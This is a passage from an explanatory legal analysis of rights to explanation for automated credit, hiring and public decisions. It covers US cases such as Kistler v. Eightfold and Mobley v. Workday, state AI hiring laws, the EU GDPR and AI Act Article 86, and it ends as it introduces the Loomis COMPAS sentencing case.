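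Measuring whether the letters are useful would take longer, because researchers would have to follow refused applicants and count how many corrected a mistake or later got a loan. They would also need a comparison group, since some applicants would do these things without a letter. A lender cannot lawfully withhold reasons for an experiment, but it could randomly choose which applicants get a bare list of factors and which get a letter that also explains how each factor counted.

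## Hiring decisions in the United States

A bank must tell an applicant why it refused her a credit card, but no general federal law requires a private employer to tell her why it rejected her for a job. The employer can send a one-line email or not reply. Federal hiring law mainly addresses discrimination, where it is stricter than credit law. A job applicant can still sue over a practice that has unequal effects by race or sex, a kind of claim that the CFPB has removed from its credit rules. If she makes an initial case of intentional discrimination, the employer must offer a lawful reason for rejecting her. But she needs some ground for suspicion before she sues, and an unexplained rejection rarely gives her one.

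### Reports from outside the company

Employers have to disclose more when they buy information about applicants. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers "consumer reports", which include background checks as well as credit files. An employer that wants to use one must follow these steps:

1. It tells the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and gets her written permission.
2. It certifies to the reporting company that it has done so, that it will follow the rules on rejection, and that it will not use the report to discriminate.
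3. If it intends to reject her even partly because of the report, it first sends her a copy and a summary of her rights.
4. If it then rejects her, it sends a second notice. She can dispute mistakes with the reporting company, which must investigate.

The employer must wait a reasonable time between the two notices, according to Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that advises employers. This is better than the credit procedure in one respect, because the applicant sees the report before the decision is final. If it lists another person's conviction, she can say so while the job is still open. But the employer does not have to tell her which entry counted against her, or how much.

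### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

These duties would apply much more widely if AI-generated scores counted as consumer reports. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik made that argument in a lawsuit against Eightfold AI, a California company that provides recruitment software to Microsoft, PayPal and many other employers. They filed in state court, and the case is now in federal court in northern California, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

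The software gives each candidate a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. Kistler and Bhaumik, in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, describe how it works, relying largely on a post by one of Eightfold's engineers:

1. A language model compares the candidate's profile with the job description. It can recognise, for instance, that a data scientist at an insurer and a machine-learning engineer at a financial technology company may have similar skills.
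2. The software calculates named features, such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority and the candidate's resemblance to people who have done well in the job.
3. Another model combines these into a prediction, based on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs.

The employer sees the candidates as a ranked list. Eightfold says in its marketing that it bases the scores on outcomes that include who got interviews, offers or jobs. Those outcomes record employers' choices, which may differ from how well people worked. A model could predict those choices accurately by copying employers' past preferences.

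In the post, the engineer also describes the scoring as "explainable". If that is accurate, Eightfold could tell a candidate that her skills overlapped too little with the job description, even if nobody could fully trace how the language model compared the two. Much of the opacity Kistler complains of would then come from secrecy rather than complexity.

The Act defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers in order to supply reports to others. A consumer report is information from such an agency that bears on a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, among other things, and that someone uses or expects to use in deciding whether to employ her. The plaintiffs argue as follows:

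1. Eightfold gathers information from outside the application, for example from LinkedIn and GitHub, and adds its own inferences about a candidate's abilities and attitudes.
2. It evaluates this information and sells the results to employers.
3. Employers use the results to decide whom to consider.
4. Therefore Eightfold sells consumer reports and has to comply with the Act.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager posts at PayPal and was not invited to an interview. She has never seen a score, so she can only allege "upon information and belief" what Eightfold collected about her. She has to show that Eightfold supplied a consumer report without following the rules, not that the score was biased or wrong. The National Law Review notes that damages of $100 to $1,000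 for each wilful violation could quickly become large for a company with a billion profiles.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses only data that candidates share intentionally or its customers provide. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In September, the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) still treated the question as open.

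Whether Eightfold resembles a credit bureau depends largely on which account of the data is right. If the software scores only what a candidate entered on the application form, Eightfold looks more like the seller of a tool, and she would learn little from a copy of its data. If the software adds an out-of-date profile from another website, Eightfold looks more like a credit bureau, and she has something to correct. The question is harder when a company scores only the candidate's own CV but trained its model on other people's. The CFPB stated in a 2024 circular that collecting data to train a scoring algorithm could make a company a consumer reporting agency. The plaintiffs cite that circular, but the CFPB withdrew it in May 2025.

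Even if the plaintiffs win, applicants will not necessarily receive explanations. Kistler would have been able to see her score and the data behind it before PayPal rejected her, but the Act would not have required anyone to tell her how the data produced the score.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's case against Workday, another maker of recruitment software, is about outcomes. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. He sued in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to Epstein Becker Green, the company has more than 11,500 clients, including over 60 per cent of the Fortune 500. The main rulings so far are:

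- In July 2024 the court let Mobley argue that Workday is directly liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools.
- In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants across the country to join the age claim.
- On 6 March 2026 she held that applicants, and not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act.
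- On 28 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that bias tests Workday had run at its lawyers' direction may remain confidential, but that the plaintiffs can obtain the underlying facts about how the tools performed.
- On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the latest complaint.

The June ruling could matter to applicants outside California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the state's discrimination law may apply to them because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools there. The judge also let one plaintiff argue that the tools penalised employment gaps linked to medical leave, using them as a proxy for disability.

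No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The March ruling is open to challenge, since two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age law's disparate-impact provision does not protect applicants.

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how often people of different ages passed the screening, not why the software rejected any particular person. For race and sex, federal law lets a plaintiff challenge a whole selection process as a single practice if nobody can separate its parts, so an employer cannot defeat such a claim just by using a complicated model. But Workday holds the data, and more than three years after Mobley sued, the two sides were still arguing over what the company had to hand over. An applicant may therefore need years of litigation before she can test the software's outcomes.

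### Audits and notices

Some states and New York City have added their own duties, which differ mainly in whether an applicant learns about the system in general or about her own case.

| Rule | In force | What the employer must provide | Explanation of an individual rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Notice and a published bias audit | No |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | Notice that it uses AI | No |
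| California privacy regulations | January 2027 | Notice, and information on request | On request |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Notice, correction and human review | Partly, and more under draft rules |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2027 | Notice naming the tool and the kinds of data | No |

New York City's law comes closest to outcome testing. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer publishes a summary. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 250 men and 150 women apply for a job, and 140 of the men and 60 of the women score above it. The rates are 56 and 40 per cent, so the "impact ratio" for women is 40 ÷ 56, or about 0.71. Federal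 agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

The audit can miss important differences. It does not have to cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's case. The median is also a poor guide if a recruiter reads only the top 40 of 400 CVs. Women could score above the median as often as men and still rarely reach the top 40.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no tool, uses an exempt one or is violating the law.

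A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that New York City had reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants may not know that anyone used a tool. The law's record is weak evidence against bias audits, since few employers seem to have been under much pressure to carry them out.

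Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and prohibits uses that discriminate. Epstein Becker Green reports that in May 2026 the state proposed rules requiring the notice to name the product, its developer, its purpose and the kinds of data it collects. The state withdrew them on 2 June without publishing a replacement, so it remains unclear how much employers must disclose. From October 2027 Connecticut will require similar details, including how the tool will assess the applicant's data. It will also bar employers from using the automation as a defence to a discrimination claim, though courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination with AI and does not treat unequal effects alone as a violation.

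Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have expressly applied discrimination law to automated systems, and an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence. The state's privacy regulations come closer to requiring an explanation. From January 2027, if a large business uses an automated system in place of human judgement, an applicant will be able to ask how the system processed her information and how the business used the result. These privacy rules would not cover the decision if a recruiter knew how to interpret the score, considered other information and had the authority to decide differently.

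### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and to assess their systems' effects every year. It would also have required employers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and it never took effect.

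In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law. According to Epstein Becker Green, xAI argued among other things that a duty to avoid unequal effects on protected groups would force it to build the state's views into its models, violating its right to free speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law. The court suspended enforcement on 27 April, with the state's agreement. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which had broad bipartisan support according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

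The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers employers, lenders, landlords and others whose automated systems "materially influence" an important decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Tools that only summarise or organise information for a person are exempt. An employer is therefore covered even if a recruiter makes the final choice from a ranked list. It has four main duties:

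1. Before using the system, it must tell people that it does so. A prominent notice near the application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.
3. On request, it must explain how to obtain and correct inaccurate personal data. This does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
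4. On request, it must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider the original evidence and have the authority to change the decision, and may not simply accept the system's output.

An employer could apparently satisfy the second duty by describing the system's role without explaining the decision. For example, it could write, "Software scored your CV, and we interviewed the people with the highest scores." The applicant would know that the score mattered but not what had lowered it.

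The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would close this gap. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the employer to give specific principal reasons, as lenders already do for credit refusals. Citing internal standards would not be enough. If a score was among the principal reasons, the employer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If the reason was an inference, such as social class inferred from someone's address and past jobs, the employer would have to identify both the inference and the data.

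Fisher Phillips (2026) concludes that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor could not produce the principal reasons for an individual result. That may be too strong, because an employer can find some reasons itself by rerunning the tool with changed inputs. But the Colorado draft would make explainability a practical condition of using the tool, much as Regulation B does in credit. It also shares a weakness with Regulation B, because it accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a specific reason, although this does not show whether either counted for or against the applicant.

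An employer might object that the attorney general cannot require the disclosures to include reasons when the legislature did not. The statute authorises rules to "clarify and implement" the disclosures, and it does not list reasons among their required contents. But the legislature said it wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions". The statute also requires a human reviewer to have access to the principal factors behind the output. Employers that offer review must therefore be able to identify those factors, although this does not show that they must disclose them to the applicant.

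The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), and the law requires final rules by 1 January 2027. xAI can renew its request to block enforcement, provided it does so within 28 days of the final rules being adopted. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could delay the new law. But xAI would need somewhat different arguments, because the new law drops the duty it attacked most directly.

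Congress could override state laws like this one, but had not done so by September 2026. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that called for challenges to burdensome state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt them. A bipartisan draft bill published in June would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that states could still regulate how employers use those models.

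### A Colorado lender's letter

The new law also applies to credit. A lender that sends the notice required by federal law does not need to send a second one if the federal notice also contains what Colorado requires. The bank that refused the applicant with two recent defaults would have to add a few sentences to its letter describing the model's role and her rights to further information, correction and review.

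The exemption for lenders covers only notices, so she could also ask for a human review, which federal credit law does not entitle her to. The review would help mainly if the loan officer had information beyond her file and the model's score.

### The applicant in 310th place

If the employer with 400 CVs runs the language model itself and uses only what the applicants sent, the Fair Credit Reporting Act probably does not apply, even if Kistler wins. Federal law would then not require the employer to tell the applicant in 310th place that software had scored her.

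In New York City she should be told about the tool and be able to find an audit, but the audit need not show how it treats people who graduated in 1996. In Colorado, under the August draft, the employer's letter could read in part:

> We did not select you for an interview. A language model scored your CV 62 out of 100, and our recruiters read only the 40 CVs with the highest scores. The main reasons for your score were the date of your degree and a lack of experience with payroll software. You can correct factual mistakes in your data and ask a person to review our decision.

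To write this truthfully, the employer has to find out what lowered the score. Suppose it rescores her CV, changing one thing at a time. The average score rises to 70 without the date of her degree and to 68 with payroll experience added. No other change moves it by more than 2 points. If the employer tries ten changes for each of the 360 applicants whose CVs nobody read, and scores each version five times to even out random variation, it needs 18,000 extra scores. That is little work for software, but someone still has to choose the changes and check that they make sense.

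Under the draft, the employer would also have to disclose an inference about age if it was a principal reason for the decision. Rerunning the model can only partly show whether it treated the date of her degree as a sign of age, so input-output explanations cannot always meet this requirement. An employer could argue that the rule covers only inferences that a system records explicitly, such as a label in a candidate's profile. That reading would be easier to comply with, but it would exclude the inferences that are hardest for an applicant to discover.

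If an employer found that age had lowered an applicant's score, an accurate letter explaining the decision could help her bring a discrimination claim. A careful employer would therefore test for the effect of age before using the model on real applicants, and change or drop the model if age mattered. The duty to explain could thus protect her even if she never read the letter. A less careful employer might avoid looking closely and give a vaguer reason, such as "qualifications".

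The reasons would also be less useful to her than similar reasons from a bank, because a bank usually compares each applicant with a fixed threshold, while her result depends on who else applied. If the 40th-highest score was 78, neither change alone would have got her an interview, but a score of 62 might have been enough in a weaker field. The employer could tell her accurately what lowered her score and still be unable to say what score she would need next time.

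Human review addresses her situation more directly, because someone would read her CV. If 100 rejected applicants asked for reviews that took ten minutes each, the employer would need about 17 hours of a trained reviewer's time. The employer might argue that this was not commercially reasonable, a term the statute does not define. The statute also does not require the employer to keep the job open, so someone else may already have it by the time she receives the letter and asks for a review.

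If the letter was false or never came, she could not sue under the new law, although she could still sue under existing discrimination law. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, employers will generally have 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the financial year in which the law takes effect, the legislature gave the attorney general's department an extra $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

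## The right to explanation in European law

In the European Union, a person's main right to an explanation depends more on whether a human took part in the decision than on whether the decision concerned a loan or a job. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle personal data in the EU. Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that it does. The AI Act of 2024 adds a second right for some decisions that people make with the help of software, but it is unclear whether anyone can use that right yet.

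### What the GDPR says

Four articles and recital 71 matter most. A recital is an introductory passage that explains a law's purpose but creates no duties by itself.

- Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people if it will make certain automated decisions about them. Article 13 applies when it collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. It must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences.
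- Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information at any time, along with a copy of her data.
- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.
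- Recital 71 says that the safeguards should also include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Its examples of automated decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

A bank that automatically refuses anyone with a default estimate above 0.6 is clearly making decisions of this kind. When an employer ranks 400 CVs and recruiters read only the top 40, nobody looks at the CV in 310th place. The employer might argue that people made the decision because recruiters read the top 40. But people chose to stop at 40 without considering that applicant, just as people at the bank chose 0.6 without considering the applicants it would refuse.

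An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every output without thinking. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, because the company had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic.

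The employer must also fit one of the exceptions. Under the guidelines, a business with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. This employer would find it harder to show that automation was necessary, because reading 400 CVs for two minutes each takes about 13 hours.

### The dispute over the text

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people no right to have a particular decision explained. In outline:

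1. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, and recitals are not binding.
2. Article 22 lists safeguards but leaves explanation out. The European Parliament had wanted to include it, and the final text did not.
3. Articles 13 and 14 apply before the organisation has decided anything, so "the logic involved" must mean how the system works in general.
4. Article 15 uses the same words and so means the same thing.
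5. Therefore people can obtain a general description of the system, but not the reasons for their own result.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. They also doubted that an organisation could describe a system properly without helping to explain its decisions. For example, if a bank gives an applicant a short scoring formula and her data, she can work out her own score. This point is weaker for a neural network, because an applicant can know in general how it works and still not know why she was refused. The disagreement therefore mattered most for the systems that are hardest to understand.

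### When a score counts as the decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, so it can be unclear who made the lending decision. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, gave a bank a poor score for an applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

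The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low. If the Court of Justice had ruled the other way, the bureau would not have had to explain the score, and the bank would not have known how to.

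The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank that lends to only 2 of every 100 applicants whose scores fall below a recommended level plainly relies on the score. If its loan officers instead examine those applicants' bank statements and approve 40 of every 100, the credit bureau has a good argument that the bank is making its own decisions.

The ruling could also matter for a company that sells scores rating job candidates, but many such companies process data only on the employer's behalf. In that case, the employer would normally have to answer the candidate's request.

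### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The Court of Justice settled the dispute over the text in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this statement did not let her understand her score, and that the agency had broken the GDPR.

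The agency gave her nothing further, but Vienna's city council, responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court. The information she already had also conflicted with the agency's actual assessment. It included a score that showed very good credit, but the assessment had led the operator to treat her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

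The Viennese court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert wanted the agency to add a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this. The Viennese court worried that a right to information would be useless if companies could give false answers without anyone noticing. It asked the Court of Justice how much information CK was entitled to.

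### What counts as an explanation

The answer, in paragraphs 57 to 62 of the judgment, is that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it produced about them. The Court of Justice set the following requirements:

- The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.
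- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The organisation should find simple ways to convey its reasons or criteria. It does not necessarily have to disclose the whole algorithm.
- The person must be able to understand which of her data the process used.
- The complexity of the process does not excuse the organisation from explaining it.
- In a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

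Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court cited recital 71 in support, but it located the right to an explanation in Article 15, so it no longer matters that recitals are not binding. The last requirement is also a partial success for two of the sceptics, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had helped develop counterfactual explanations as something companies could offer whether or not the law required it.

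The word "actually" rules out a plausible justification that had nothing to do with the result, even if it satisfied the applicant. The Court also held that if the agency's real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result it had sent to CK, the agency had to explain how it reached the real one.

The ruling does not exclude opaque models, though its refusal to accept complexity as an excuse might suggest that it does. A bank can work out a counterfactual for any model by rerunning it. Suppose the bank in the running example operates in Europe and the refused applicant asks for an explanation. It could write:

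> Our software used your income, employment, existing debts and credit history to estimate how likely you were to default. The estimate was 80 per cent, and we refuse loans when it is above 60 per cent. Without your two recent defaults, it would have been 55 per cent, and we would have approved the loan. You can give us your view, contest the decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

She learns more from this reply than from the American letter, because it shows what difference the defaults made. But an American lender must tell her that she can ask, whereas under Article 15 she has to know this herself. The bank also normally has a month to reply. Like any counterfactual, the reply could leave out a factor she would have objected to. The Court left national courts to decide whether a reply with such an omission still explains the principles "actually applied".

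Complying is harder when a language model scores a whole CV. The employer can truthfully say how much the date of the applicant's degree lowered her score. But if the employer cannot tell whether the model used the date as a sign of age, it cannot fully state the principle the model applied.

A 2023 directive on consumer loans goes further than Article 15 by covering any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Member states were to apply it from 20 November 2026. The lender must tell a refused applicant about the automated processing, and the applicant can ask for a clear explanation and a human review.

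### Trade secrets

Austrian law had gone further than protecting particular secrets. As a rule, it denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance like this. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, the procedure is as follows:

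1. The organisation gives the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court handling the case.
2. The authority or court weighs the applicant's interests against those of the company and any other people concerned.
3. It decides how much the applicant may see, which can be all of the information or part of it. Protecting a secret should not lead to a refusal to tell her anything.

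This partly addresses the Viennese court's concern about false answers. CK could not check her score against other customers' scores without seeing their data, but a judge could make the comparison for her. An authority could also check the bank's letter by rerunning the model. Staff at data protection authorities must by law keep such information confidential.

The procedure does little for someone who never complains, and it can be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, after which the case went back to Vienna. Companies may also have less to protect than they claim. One counterfactual reveals very little about a model with hundreds of factors, so a bank has a weak case for refusing to give one on grounds of secrecy. It would have a stronger case for withholding what was on the expert's list, which included the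 formula itself.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer considers the bank's estimate, looks at the applicant's bank statements and then refuses her, the decision is not solely automated. She can still get a copy of her data, but she cannot rely on the judgment in CK's case to have the refusal explained. Article 86 of the AI Act was meant for decisions like this. Its conditions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, are that:

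- the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, made a decision on the basis of its output;
- the system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person;
- the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Where the right to explanation applies, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

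| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any automated processing of personal data | AI systems on the Annex III list |
| A person makes the final decision | Generally not covered | Covered |
| Who must answer | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The organisation that used the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

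The GDPR covers even a short formula that a bank employee wrote, while the AI Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply where the GDPR or another EU law already gives someone a right to an explanation, so it matters most in hiring, when a recruiter makes the final choice. Suppose software ranks a candidate 25th, and a recruiter reads her CV and rejects her because she has no payroll experience. The employer would have to explain both the ranking's part in the decision and the recruiter's reason. Colorado's new statute clearly requires only the first of these.

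Some tools for hiring or lending are not classed as high-risk because they perform only a narrow task, such as converting CVs into a standard format. But a tool that evaluates individuals from their personal data, as a CV scorer does, always counts as high-risk if its use is on the list of high-risk uses. The supplier itself decides whether its tool is exempt. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that suppliers no longer have to publish their reasons in the EU's database.

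The level of detail required in an Article 86 explanation is open to argument. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European federation of consumer organisations BEUC, argues that the judgment in CK's case should guide the answer, because both laws require something "meaningful" and both exist to let people defend their rights. The argument is persuasive on this point. BEUC's hope that explanations will also reveal biased data or poor validation, so that people can complain to the authorities that supervise AI products, seems too optimistic. An employer could accurately describe the main elements of one rejection without mentioning how the software was tested, and might not know how it was tested.

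BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines that encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request. It also proposes that a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation must give its reasons within a short deadline. Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply.

### When Article 86 applies

The timetable changed a few days before the right was due to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and in force from 27 July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The relevant dates are now:

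- **2 August 2026:** the AI Act's general date of application, which the amendment left unchanged. It covers Chapter IX, where Article 86 stands.
- **2 December 2027:** the new date for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, for systems on the Annex III list. The old date was 2 August 2026.

On one reading, people have been able to use Article 86 since August 2026, because the amendment postponed particular sections of Chapter III and did not touch that article. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) indirectly supports this reading. It advises businesses that the delay is limited to Chapter III and that other duties concerning high-risk systems remain in place. However, its example is the duty of transparency towards users, and it does not mention Article 86.

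On the other reading, the right covers no systems until December 2027. Article 86 applies to "high-risk" systems, and *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among the postponed sections. An employer could argue that its software is not legally high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, which already exists.

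The guides that businesses and lawyers published in the summer of 2026 do not settle the matter. FPF does not discuss Article 86. FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026), from Luxembourg's industry federation, does not name it in a list of what took effect in August, but the list includes unspecified "general AI Act provisions". A consumer manual on the website of Austria's social ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but it predates the postponement. A court or the European Commission may have to resolve the question.

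Another provision could delay the right further. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is already on the market before the rules in Chapter III take effect, the Act applies to its operators only once its design changes significantly. EDRi warns that this gives companies a reason to release systems before December 2027. The term "operators" includes deployers, so an employer using an older tool might argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86. The European Union's own account of the exemption is mostly about suppliers and certification, so an applicant could argue that lawmakers did not mean the exemption to remove the right to an explanation.

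Even if the right already applies, a rejected candidate may not know she can use it. A separate duty requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, as Stanciu (2025) notes in a presentation on Article 86. That duty is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it does not begin until December 2027. The candidate may also have trouble finding an authority to complain to. FPF reported in the summer that several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise some of these systems.

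### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package of changes to digital law. The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so the employer with 400 CVs could meet this test even though a recruiter could read them in 13 hours. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

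The proposal would also let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might try to use this to refuse a request from a rejected candidate who wanted an explanation as evidence for a discrimination claim. The Commission split off the AI Act amendments so that they could pass before August 2026. The GDPR changes were still under negotiation when White & Case reported on the package that summer.

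The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Organisations could previously make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement only on the basis of contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets them do so on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. People also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, but British courts do not have to follow the EU judgment in CK's case, because it came after the UK left.

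## Decisions by public authorities

Someone whose benefits the state has stopped cannot apply elsewhere, the way a refused borrower can try another bank. Officials also have only the powers that the law grants, so a welfare office that stops a payment needs a reason that the law allows, whereas a bank may refuse a loan for any reason that the law does not forbid.

Courts enforce the legal limits on officials' decisions through judicial review. The judge normally asks whether the official had the power to decide, considered the factors the law requires, ignored those it forbids and followed a fair procedure, rather than whether the official reached the best result. The judge needs the official's reasons to check this. A good record of outcomes is not enough, because an office that is right 98 per cent of the time still acts unlawfully if it has no power to decide.

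In the United States, the Constitution adds a right to due process. Before the state takes someone's life, liberty or property, it must generally tell them the case against them and hear their answer. The right has limits. For example, a teacher with a contract has a property interest in keeping her job, but someone applying for a teaching post usually has none.

Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, separates three problems with opacity. Opaque decisions may be worse than they would be under scrutiny, they may hide forbidden grounds such as race, and some may be illegitimate because how an authority reaches them matters as much as the answer. Only the third problem makes opacity wrong in itself. Chesterman's main example is a court judgment, where the argument that respect requires an explanation is also most convincing. But he notes that juries need not give reasons, so even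 in court a decision can be legitimate without them.

### A secret risk score

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending using a formula its owner keeps secret. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, and Loomis's were all high. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. The sentence included six years in prison.

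Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected his appeal for these reasons:

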